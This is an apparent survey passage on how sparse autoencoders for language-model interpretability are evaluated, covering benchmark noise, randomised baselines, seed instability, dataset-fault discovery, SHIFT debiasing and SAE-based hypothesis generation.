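An ordinary SAE is trained on the reconstruction error with both latents available. That error is zero with or without absorption, so training favours absorption, which uses one fewer latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first latent must also reconstruct its part of the input without the second, so training favours keeping the first latent active.

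Bussmann and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with a known hierarchy of features. In an ordinary SAE, the general latents were inactive whenever a more specific one was active, while in the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active. However, the Matryoshka SAE had slightly worse reconstruction and took somewhat longer to train.

On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided the harm from larger dictionaries. Their SCR scores generally rose with dictionary size, and their absorption got only slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues took this as a sign that other SAE faults might also be easier to fix than people thought. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not ensure that an SAE finds the same useful latents in every training run.

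### Noise between repeated runs

David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench and worked on the original absorption study, audited these measures in 2026. He examined six scores: automated interpretation, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The original sparse probing version uses five datasets, and the one added after the benchmark's publication uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. He did not audit absorption, which he regards as a test for a specific fault, or unlearning, which needs chat models.

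He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs was noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.9\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having only five runs from which to estimate the noise.

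| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |
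| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 10 latents deleted, two SAEs' TPP scores had to differ by about 0.039 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the average score of 0.025. The other measures were much less noisy, and results were similar for three more SAEs from different models. Fixing the seed makes a benchmark repeatable, but it hides this noise without reducing it.

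### Agreement with known features

A steady score may still not reflect how good an SAE is. To check this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, which combine 16,384 known features. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, and he expected it to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He then matched each latent's direction to a known feature and used the average similarity as the measure of the SAE's true quality. The table shows the rank correlation between this quality and the SCR and TPP scores, where +1 means that better SAEs always score higher and −1 means that they always score lower.

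| Score | 10 latents deleted | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features the SAE should have learned | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

SCR looks reasonable with 10 latents deleted, but with 500 deleted, better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 deleted, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built by hand from the true features. When he changed how often the features occurred or how much their strength varied, the correlation between SCR score and SAE quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, although he had only five trained SAEs for each variation.

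TPP had no relationship with quality when 10 latents were deleted. At every setting, it tracked quality better on features the SAEs were not expected to have learned, which suggests that it measures some mixing between features.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations from +0.48 to +0.87 on features the SAEs should have learned. But it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated interpretation this way, because both need real language.

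Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that they no longer matched its latents. The SAE's sparse probing and automated interpretation scores hardly changed, because those tests use only the encoder. An SAE can therefore do well on both tests and still be useless for steering, which uses the decoder. The RAVEL, SCR and TPP scores collapsed, so even the two measures that Chanin rejects can detect an SAE this badly broken.

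### Telling training stages and designs apart

For the third check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretation and the combined RAVEL score improved as training continued. TPP scores fell over the same period for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were deleted, and SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs with only 10 deleted.

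Karvonen and colleagues had reported in 2024 that both scores rise during training. The two findings may be compatible, because they cover different ranges of training. Karvonen and colleagues started from untrained SAEs and stopped after about 200 million tokens, with most of the increase at the beginning. Chanin measured the trend from 100 million tokens onwards.

A falling score also doesn't prove that the measure is faulty, because an SAE may really become worse at separating concepts as it trains. Training improves reconstruction and sparsity, but Karvonen and colleagues observed that absorption increases with training time. The artificial data are better evidence against SCR and TPP because the true quality of the SAEs is known.

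Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each with three different seeds. Only seven of 34 scores showed a reliable difference between the variants. Four of these measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use, two came from the 113-dataset probing test, and one was the combined RAVEL score. For most of the others, random variation between or within training runs affected the score more than the design did. The scores ranked the four very different SAEs in broadly similar orders (average correlation +0.44), but their rankings of the four similar ones were almost unrelated (+0.08).

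Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and advises against using the two halves of the RAVEL score separately. He considers the 113-dataset version of sparse probing the most reliable of the six scores, which he attributes to its larger number of datasets and more careful probe training. Even that version separates variants of the same design poorly.

### Which findings of 2025 still stand

Chanin's audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs. They did best on five measures, but he rejects two of these, SCR and TPP, which can no longer count as independent support. Their lead on a third, sparse probing, was small. The other two are absorption, which he did not audit, and RAVEL, whose combined score was steady but which he could not check against known features. Matryoshka SAEs may still be better at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues mostly reported SCR with 20 latents deleted, where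 its correlation with true quality was still positive.

The audit also leaves only one of the three main pieces of evidence that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well. That evidence comes from absorption, and the original absorption study found the same trend.

The warning about reconstruction has better support. *SynthSAEBench* found that some SAEs improved their reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features. So although reconstruction error was the most consistent score in Chanin's training runs, it can still consistently rank a worse SAE higher.

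The audit does little to weaken the evidence that baselines outperform SAEs. The gap between 0.70 and 0.87 on RAVEL is about 40 times the smallest reliable difference, and neither the 113-dataset study nor AxBench used SCR or TPP. The audit matters more for claims that a new SAE design improves on earlier ones. A small gain on SAEBench from a single training run may be due to chance, and researchers who choose designs by such gains could work for a long time without making SAEs more useful.

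## Trained SAEs against randomised ones

A high benchmark score shows that an SAE learned something from training only if an SAE that could not have learned it scores lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This false result arose because the standard analysis did not correct for testing so many regions at once. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should likewise test their methods on systems that cannot contain what the methods are meant to find.

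Researchers can randomise either part of the SAE or the language model. If randomising part of the SAE hardly lowers its score, the score doesn't depend on what that part would have learned. If they randomise the language model and train the SAE as usual, a high score can't reflect anything the model learned.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20), and checked how close the nearest latent came to each true feature.

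When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them very common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without learning the rest.

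The features in this test were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model. *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial features are correlated and form hierarchies, treats such tests as a lower bound, because a design that fails when activations really are sums of features is unlikely to work on a language model. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on that data, TopK again came closest to the true features and Matryoshka was furthest away. The designs that explained more variance there also tended to find better features. Reconstruction can therefore help to rank SAEs in some cases, but a figure such as 71% is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found.

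### Freezing half of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped kinds:

- **Frozen Decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, so chance largely decides which texts activate a latent. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
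- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

The third kind came from observing that, 5% of the way through ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, although most of its latents' directions had barely moved. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

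The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is SAEBench's sparse probing accuracy, and editing is its RAVEL score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
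| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The trained SAE averaged 0.90 on automated interpretation, and the Soft-Frozen one averaged 0.88. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The randomised SAEs had latents for measurements and quantities, future events and deadlines, and words describing kindness.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, the Frozen Decoder for probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for editing, and no single baseline performed comparably to the trained SAEs on every measure. They ran 30 significance tests per measure, across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the 30 tests for one-latent probing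 and 20 of the 30 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, some of the other tests could easily have missed a real difference. On the other hand, the 30 tests include some poor ways of choosing the random directions, one of which produced an SAE that explained no variance.

Probing and automated interpretation use only the SAE's encoder, and both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their good results on these two measures don't show that training is unnecessary. The Frozen Encoder is the fairer check, and it had the lowest one-latent probing accuracy. Even so, its 0.638 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and close to the 0.65 that SAEBench reported for single dimensions of the raw activations at the same layer. The trained SAE's 0.721 is not far above either figure, which counts against the SAE as well as the test.

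The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction $d_0$, at right angles to a concept's direction *c*, with both of length 1. It can move to

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,c$$

and still satisfy the constraint, because its similarity to $d_0$ is exactly 0.8. Its similarity to the concept is now 0.6. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. The latent can therefore point towards the concept about 30 times as strongly as chance would allow. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given concept lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match but not a partial one. Partial matches can't easily explain everything, though. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the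 latent's similarity to the concept to about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.681.

The editing results at the other two sites are less informative because they compare random baselines with trained SAEs that hardly work. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, and an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure. By that standard, five-latent probing is a better test than one-latent probing in the table above, because it separates the trained SAE more clearly from all three baselines.

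### SAEs trained on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the SAE alone and randomised the language model. They used the Pythia models, a public family, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained TopK SAEs on five versions of the model:

- the ordinary trained model
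- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice

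Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in new passages. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two smaller models and got similar results.

The smallest model was an exception, since its random versions scored relatively low. Earlier work had also found clear differences between trained and random versions of single-layer and chess-playing models.

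Text has a structure of its own, which may explain how an SAE can find interpretable latents in a model that has learned nothing. Suppose a token's activation is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists which of many possible properties are present and is mostly zeros, and the columns of *D* are their directions. A random layer that multiplies the activation by a matrix *W* produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few properties are present, and an SAE can learn the new directions. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with non-linear parts also preserved this kind of structure, and may have made it sparser. They leave open which effect matters more. Either way, the SAE could describe the activations correctly without revealing anything the model learned.

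The latents themselves did differ. One latent from a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the token "lat", both in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times* and in the surname Dovlatov. To measure this narrowness, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activity that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

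$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description tended to be.

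This supports what several people argued when the study appeared. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation method and offered to bet that latents from random models were much worse than those from real ones. Another said that single-token latents are the easiest to score well on, because a description such as "activates on this token" predicts them almost perfectly. Commenters also noted that Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023, and that its researchers had found many single-token latents in a random one-layer model but could make little sense of the others.

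The first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The title of the 2026 ICLR version refers to the metrics instead, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. One reader in the online discussion concluded that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. The entropy results count against the strongest form of that view, because the trained model had a kind of latent that the random ones lacked. But those results don't show what share of a trained model's latents could have come from the text alone.

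### Changing only the random seed

If an SAE finds the model's own concepts, a second SAE trained in the same way should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions *e* and once for the decoder directions *d*. Latent *i* in the first SAE and latent *j* in the second counted as shared only if both procedures paired them and

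$$\cos(e_i, e'_j) \ge 0.7 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7$$

SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even in a comparison of nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

ReLU SAEs shared more latents with each other than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90% of latents shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly come from that seed.

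Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

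A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), suggests a milder explanation. Groups of unstable latents often lie in a small subspace that every SAE finds but divides into different directions, just as the same plane can be described with different pairs of axes. The study tested this with 100 artificial features, 80 with their own separate directions and 20 squeezed into a shared plane. When the seed changed, the 80 reappeared almost perfectly, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study also found that unstable latents in real SAEs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. The disagreement between SAEs may therefore do little harm to a probe that combines many latents, but it is still a problem for anyone who labels a single latent and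 treats it as one of the model's concepts.

Ghosh and colleagues found that the usual scores can miss this problem. They compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared latent at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Yet reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to the reference at 5 million. The SAE trained on fewer tokens was still related to the reference, since the encoder and decoder pairings agreed for two-thirds of its latents, but few of the directions were close. Ghosh and colleagues recommend training on fewer tokens when only the overall scores matter, and separately checking that latents reappear before drawing conclusions from individual ones.

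## Finding what nobody was looking for

Detection, steering and unlearning all start from a concept that someone has chosen. SAEs have done better at finding things researchers did not know to look for, such as a fault in a dataset or an odd behaviour in a model. An SAE gives researchers thousands of latents with descriptions to look through before anyone has labelled any examples. But simple methods have since matched SAEs on several of these tasks too.

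### Faults in datasets

In an early version of their test on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks. The harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to classify questions as harmless. The team was not sure it would have noticed this with linear probes alone unless it had read through the data.

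The fault was in the data, so the SAE did not have to be trained on the model the team wanted to probe. Smith and colleagues suggest running a dataset through a small model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2, before using the dataset to train something based on a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found two more faults among their 113 datasets. The first was in CoLA, a set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent responded to ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. It also activated on some sentences labelled grammatical, many of which did look ungrammatical. The team had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the label on 25% of them. When CoLA's creators ran a similar check, native English speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels, so the language models may have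 been too strict.

The task in the second dataset is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. One latent had an AUROC of 0.82 on this task but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Because the probes used only the last token, they could do well without learning anything else about AI writing.

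Ordinary probes found both faults as well. On CoLA, logistic regression on the raw activations picked out sentences whose "grammatical" label was wrong. For the AI texts, the team ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was most active on punctuation. Smith and colleagues accept that this method might have exposed their question marks too.

The SAE kept one advantage on CoLA. The team trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression, a probe with 128 latents, and the single latent. Measured against the language models' vote, all three classifiers and the original labels were about equally accurate. But on the sentences whose original labels disagreed with the vote, the single latent did best, followed by the 128-latent probe, with logistic regression well behind.

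This doesn't make the latent a better judge of grammar overall. The original labels match the vote on 75% of sentences, which are all of the correctly labelled ones and none of the mislabelled ones. Suppose a classifier also scores 75% but is right on 60% of the mislabelled sentences. It can then be right on only 80% of the others:

$$0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.75$$

A classifier with a single input has little capacity to learn the annotators' mistakes, which makes it useful for finding them. Across the 113 datasets, however, sparse probes did not on average provide the expected protection against bad labels.

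Kantamneni and colleagues mention two other advantages of SAEs for this work. Websites such as Neuronpedia already describe the latents, and separate latents can reveal several independent patterns that a probe blends into one. The descriptions still need checking, because a latent that recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

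*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deliberately runs the same kind of search, using SAEs to find specific language patterns in AI-written text. It reports that these patterns make strong classifiers.

### Removing gender from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing a spurious correlation from a classifier when nobody can collect better data. SAEBench's spurious correlation removal is an automated version of SHIFT, and both use biographies of male professors and female nurses. In SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that most affect the classifier's predictions and decides which are irrelevant to the profession. The researchers set those latents to zero and can then train the classifier further on the same biased data.

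SHIFT does not require anyone to label biographies by gender. The researchers could not run the same procedure on neurons because they could not tell what the neurons responded to. Instead, they compared SHIFT with a version that used balanced data to choose neurons, which gave that version an unfair advantage.

SHIFT with further training raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced biographies from 63% to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. It became one of the best-known examples of a useful application of an SAE.

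Some of the latents, though, just detected the word "he" or women's names. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore tried deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the remaining text.

| Method | Accuracy on balanced biographies |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on biased data | 63% |
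| SHIFT with further training | 93% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 (as in the original study) | 86.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93% |

The post also examined which latents SHIFT depended on. The original study had removed 55, of which ten came from the model's embeddings, where each token's representation does not yet depend on the words around it. Removing all 55, without further training, gave an accuracy of 88.5%. Removing only the ten gave 85.6%, and removing only the other 45 gave 84%. For whichever combination of gender and profession the classifier handled worst, removing the ten gave 72.3% and removing the other 45 gave 58.5%. Most of SHIFT's benefit could therefore have come from latents that do little more than recognise words.

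Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and is less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He still thinks the idea is sound, and is impressed that it can remove a known correlation without any data that isolate it. He knows of only one other kind of method that could do so. Deleting words requires someone to list them, which is easy for gender. It is much harder to list words that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that tells people what they already think.

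Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as they would into interpretability. The value of SHIFT depends on how many important concepts there are for which nobody can collect clean examples. Researchers can't learn that number from the task of classifying nurses and professors, even by testing new methods on it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces one such method, which also removes gender-related latents and is about as accurate as SHIFT.

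### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The regular-expression result came from a problem at Benchify, a software start-up that used a language model to write tests for code. Benchify wanted the model to avoid regular expressions, because tests that used them raised more false alarms, but the model kept using them. When the company changed its long prompt to stress this rule, the model began to break other rules. Having a second model rewrite the answers did not help either.

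In late 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression, and edited the activations only then. This worked better than using directions learned from labelled examples. It also had fewer side effects than a prompt, because a prompt is present on every request and the edit was inactive most of the time.

The labelled examples were scarce and hard to make, so a better set might have produced a better probe. The study also did not test rejection sampling, a simpler method that discards any code containing a regular expression and has the model try again. Karvonen later called it a strong baseline that the team had not considered, and suspected it would do well.

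Rejection sampling gets expensive when there are many rules. If the model breaks one rule 10% of the time, it needs 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts per acceptable answer. With 20 such rules, broken independently, it needs

$$\frac{1}{0.9^{20}} \approx 8.2$$

attempts. If steering reduced each failure rate to 1%, the number would fall to about 1.2. Steering might therefore be worthwhile when a model has to follow many rules, or rules that a program can't check. Benchify had not put the SAE into production at the time. Smith and colleagues regarded the case as somewhat niche, since "is a regex" is a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily.

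### Known and unknown concepts

By mid-2025, some researchers thought the field had been testing SAEs on the wrong tasks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. Detection, steering and unlearning are of the first kind, since the method acts on a concept that a person has supplied. In discovery, a person asks a question, such as what makes readers click on a headline, and the method has to find the concept. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all concern the first kind of task, and that SAEs are especially good at discovery.

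An "unknown" concept here can be a familiar one. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it attracts readers.

The argument is that probes and prompts can act directly on a concept someone already has in mind, but are much less help to someone who needs a list of candidate concepts. An SAE provides such a list, which is long enough to include unexpected concepts and short enough to search.

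A latent's low sensitivity does less harm in discovery than in detection. A researcher who only wants ideas can take the latent's description, have a language model check every text for the concept, and test the idea on the results. The test then doesn't depend on the latent's activations, and the check will expose a bad description. For the same reason, it matters less that an SAE trained from a different random seed might have produced a different list of latents.

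Peng and colleagues discuss two main successes, their own work on generating hypotheses and an Anthropic study of how Claude produces particular answers. The Anthropic study used a close relative of SAEs. When Claude finished the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was already active. This suggested that Claude plans its rhymes before it writes the next line, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed it.

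The distinction fits most of the results, although Peng and colleagues drew it after many of those results were known. They acknowledge a growing number of successes with known concepts, such as steering with the better-chosen latents of Arad and colleagues. The distinction also doesn't guarantee that SAEs will outperform simpler methods at discovery. An ordinary probe also found the full stops in the AI texts, which were an unknown concept.

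### Hypotheses about text

The best test of SAEs for discovery is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compares them with other methods for the same job. Its method, HypotheSAEs, starts with a set of texts and an outcome for each, such as a review and its star rating:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
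2. Use a regression that sets most weights to zero to choose the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Have GPT-4o describe each chosen latent from texts that activate it strongly and weakly. Make several descriptions and keep the one that best predicts which texts are which.

Each description is then a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

A description never matches its latent perfectly, so a predictive latent could still lead to a useless hypothesis. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go wrong. Let *Y* be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *S(Z)* be the difference in average outcome between texts that activate the latent and texts that don't, and *S(C)* the same difference between texts with and without the described concept. Then

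$$|S(C) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-m}{q}$$

Here *m* measures how well the description fits. It is the smaller of two fractions: the fraction of texts activating the latent that contain the concept, and the fraction of texts containing the concept that activate the latent. The number *q* is close to 1 when both the latent and the concept are rare.

Suppose headlines that activate a latent win 60% of comparisons with a rival headline, and the rest win 48%, so *S(Z)* is 0.12. If *m* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.9, the limit is about 0.06, so the described concept must make a difference of at least 0.06. If *m* is 0.8, the limit is 0.22, which is larger than *S(Z)* and so guarantees nothing. The result shows why accurate descriptions matter, but researchers still have to test each hypothesis on new data.

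Movva and colleagues did this on three datasets: pairs of headlines for the same article, restaurant reviews on Yelp, and speeches in the US Congress, with the speaker's party as the outcome. They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic sorts texts into topics by their embeddings. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model some examples and asks it for hypotheses directly.

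Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis, and a hypothesis counted as a success if it still predicted the outcome after controlling for the method's other 19. This rewards a method for finding different ideas instead of 20 versions of the same one.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost on the speeches |
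|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs found nearly twice as many successful hypotheses as the next best method. It could learn from every speech and review, while Movva and colleagues limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 examples to keep costs down. But all the methods had the full training set for the headlines, and HypotheSAEs had its largest lead there.

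The other methods won a few comparisons. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, explaining 78% of the variance against 76%. But its most predictive hypotheses nearly restated the rating; one was that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal overall. The SAE's hypotheses were more specific, including food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices. In a separate test of how well the methods rediscovered known topics, BERTopic's descriptions of bills in Congress were closer to the right answers (0.88 against 0.78). BERTopic was also the cheapest method in the table, although HypotheSAEs costs about the same when it makes only one description per latent, and still does better.

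Selecting dimensions of the embeddings directly, without the SAE, tests whether the SAE itself is responsible. Peng and colleagues report that this produced worse hypotheses. SAEs have usually outperformed single raw dimensions in this kind of comparison.

A classic study of the speeches had identified 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, which predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74 by adding 33 hypotheses from its SAE. For instance, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats but doesn't show what they say about those companies, while the matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticises the oil industry.

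One weakness is that a latent may predict the outcome only because of some third factor. For example, the subject of a speech might predict the speaker's party only because of the state the speaker represents. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for such factors when selecting latents.

HypotheSAEs trains its SAE on embeddings of whole texts, with only about a thousand latents, so its success is evidence that SAEs can organise a set of texts usefully. It doesn't show that SAEs find the concepts a language model uses in its own computation.

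### Comparing models by what they write

Jiang, Sun and colleagues, including Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda of the Google DeepMind team, used a larger SAE in a similar way to study the output of language models in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Their method passes each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which of the SAE's roughly 65,000 latents are active anywhere in the text. The texts can come from other models, so one SAE is enough to compare many models.

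Jiang and colleagues compare two sets of texts by calculating, for each latent, the difference between the share of texts in which it is active in one set and the share in the other. A language model then summarises the descriptions of the latents with the largest differences as hypotheses. In the baselines, a language model compares the answers to each prompt directly, then summarises or groups the differences it finds. A language-model judge checked how often each proposed property occurred. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much.

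One finding was that Grok-4 clears up ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. One riddle described eggs in a carton but ended with a question about how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 responded that there had been no mention of a basket and went through the possible meanings.

The same method can look for pairs of concepts that occur together unexpectedly. If *p(i)* is the share of texts in which latent *i* is active, and *p(i, j)* the share in which both *i* and *j* are active, the strength of their association is

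$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\ln \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that are only ever active together. Suppose that, among 1,000 texts, one latent is active in 20, another in 15, and both in 10. If they were unrelated, both would be active in only 0.3 texts on average. Their NPMI is 0.76. Jiang and colleagues keep pairs with a high NPMI whose descriptions have little in common, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

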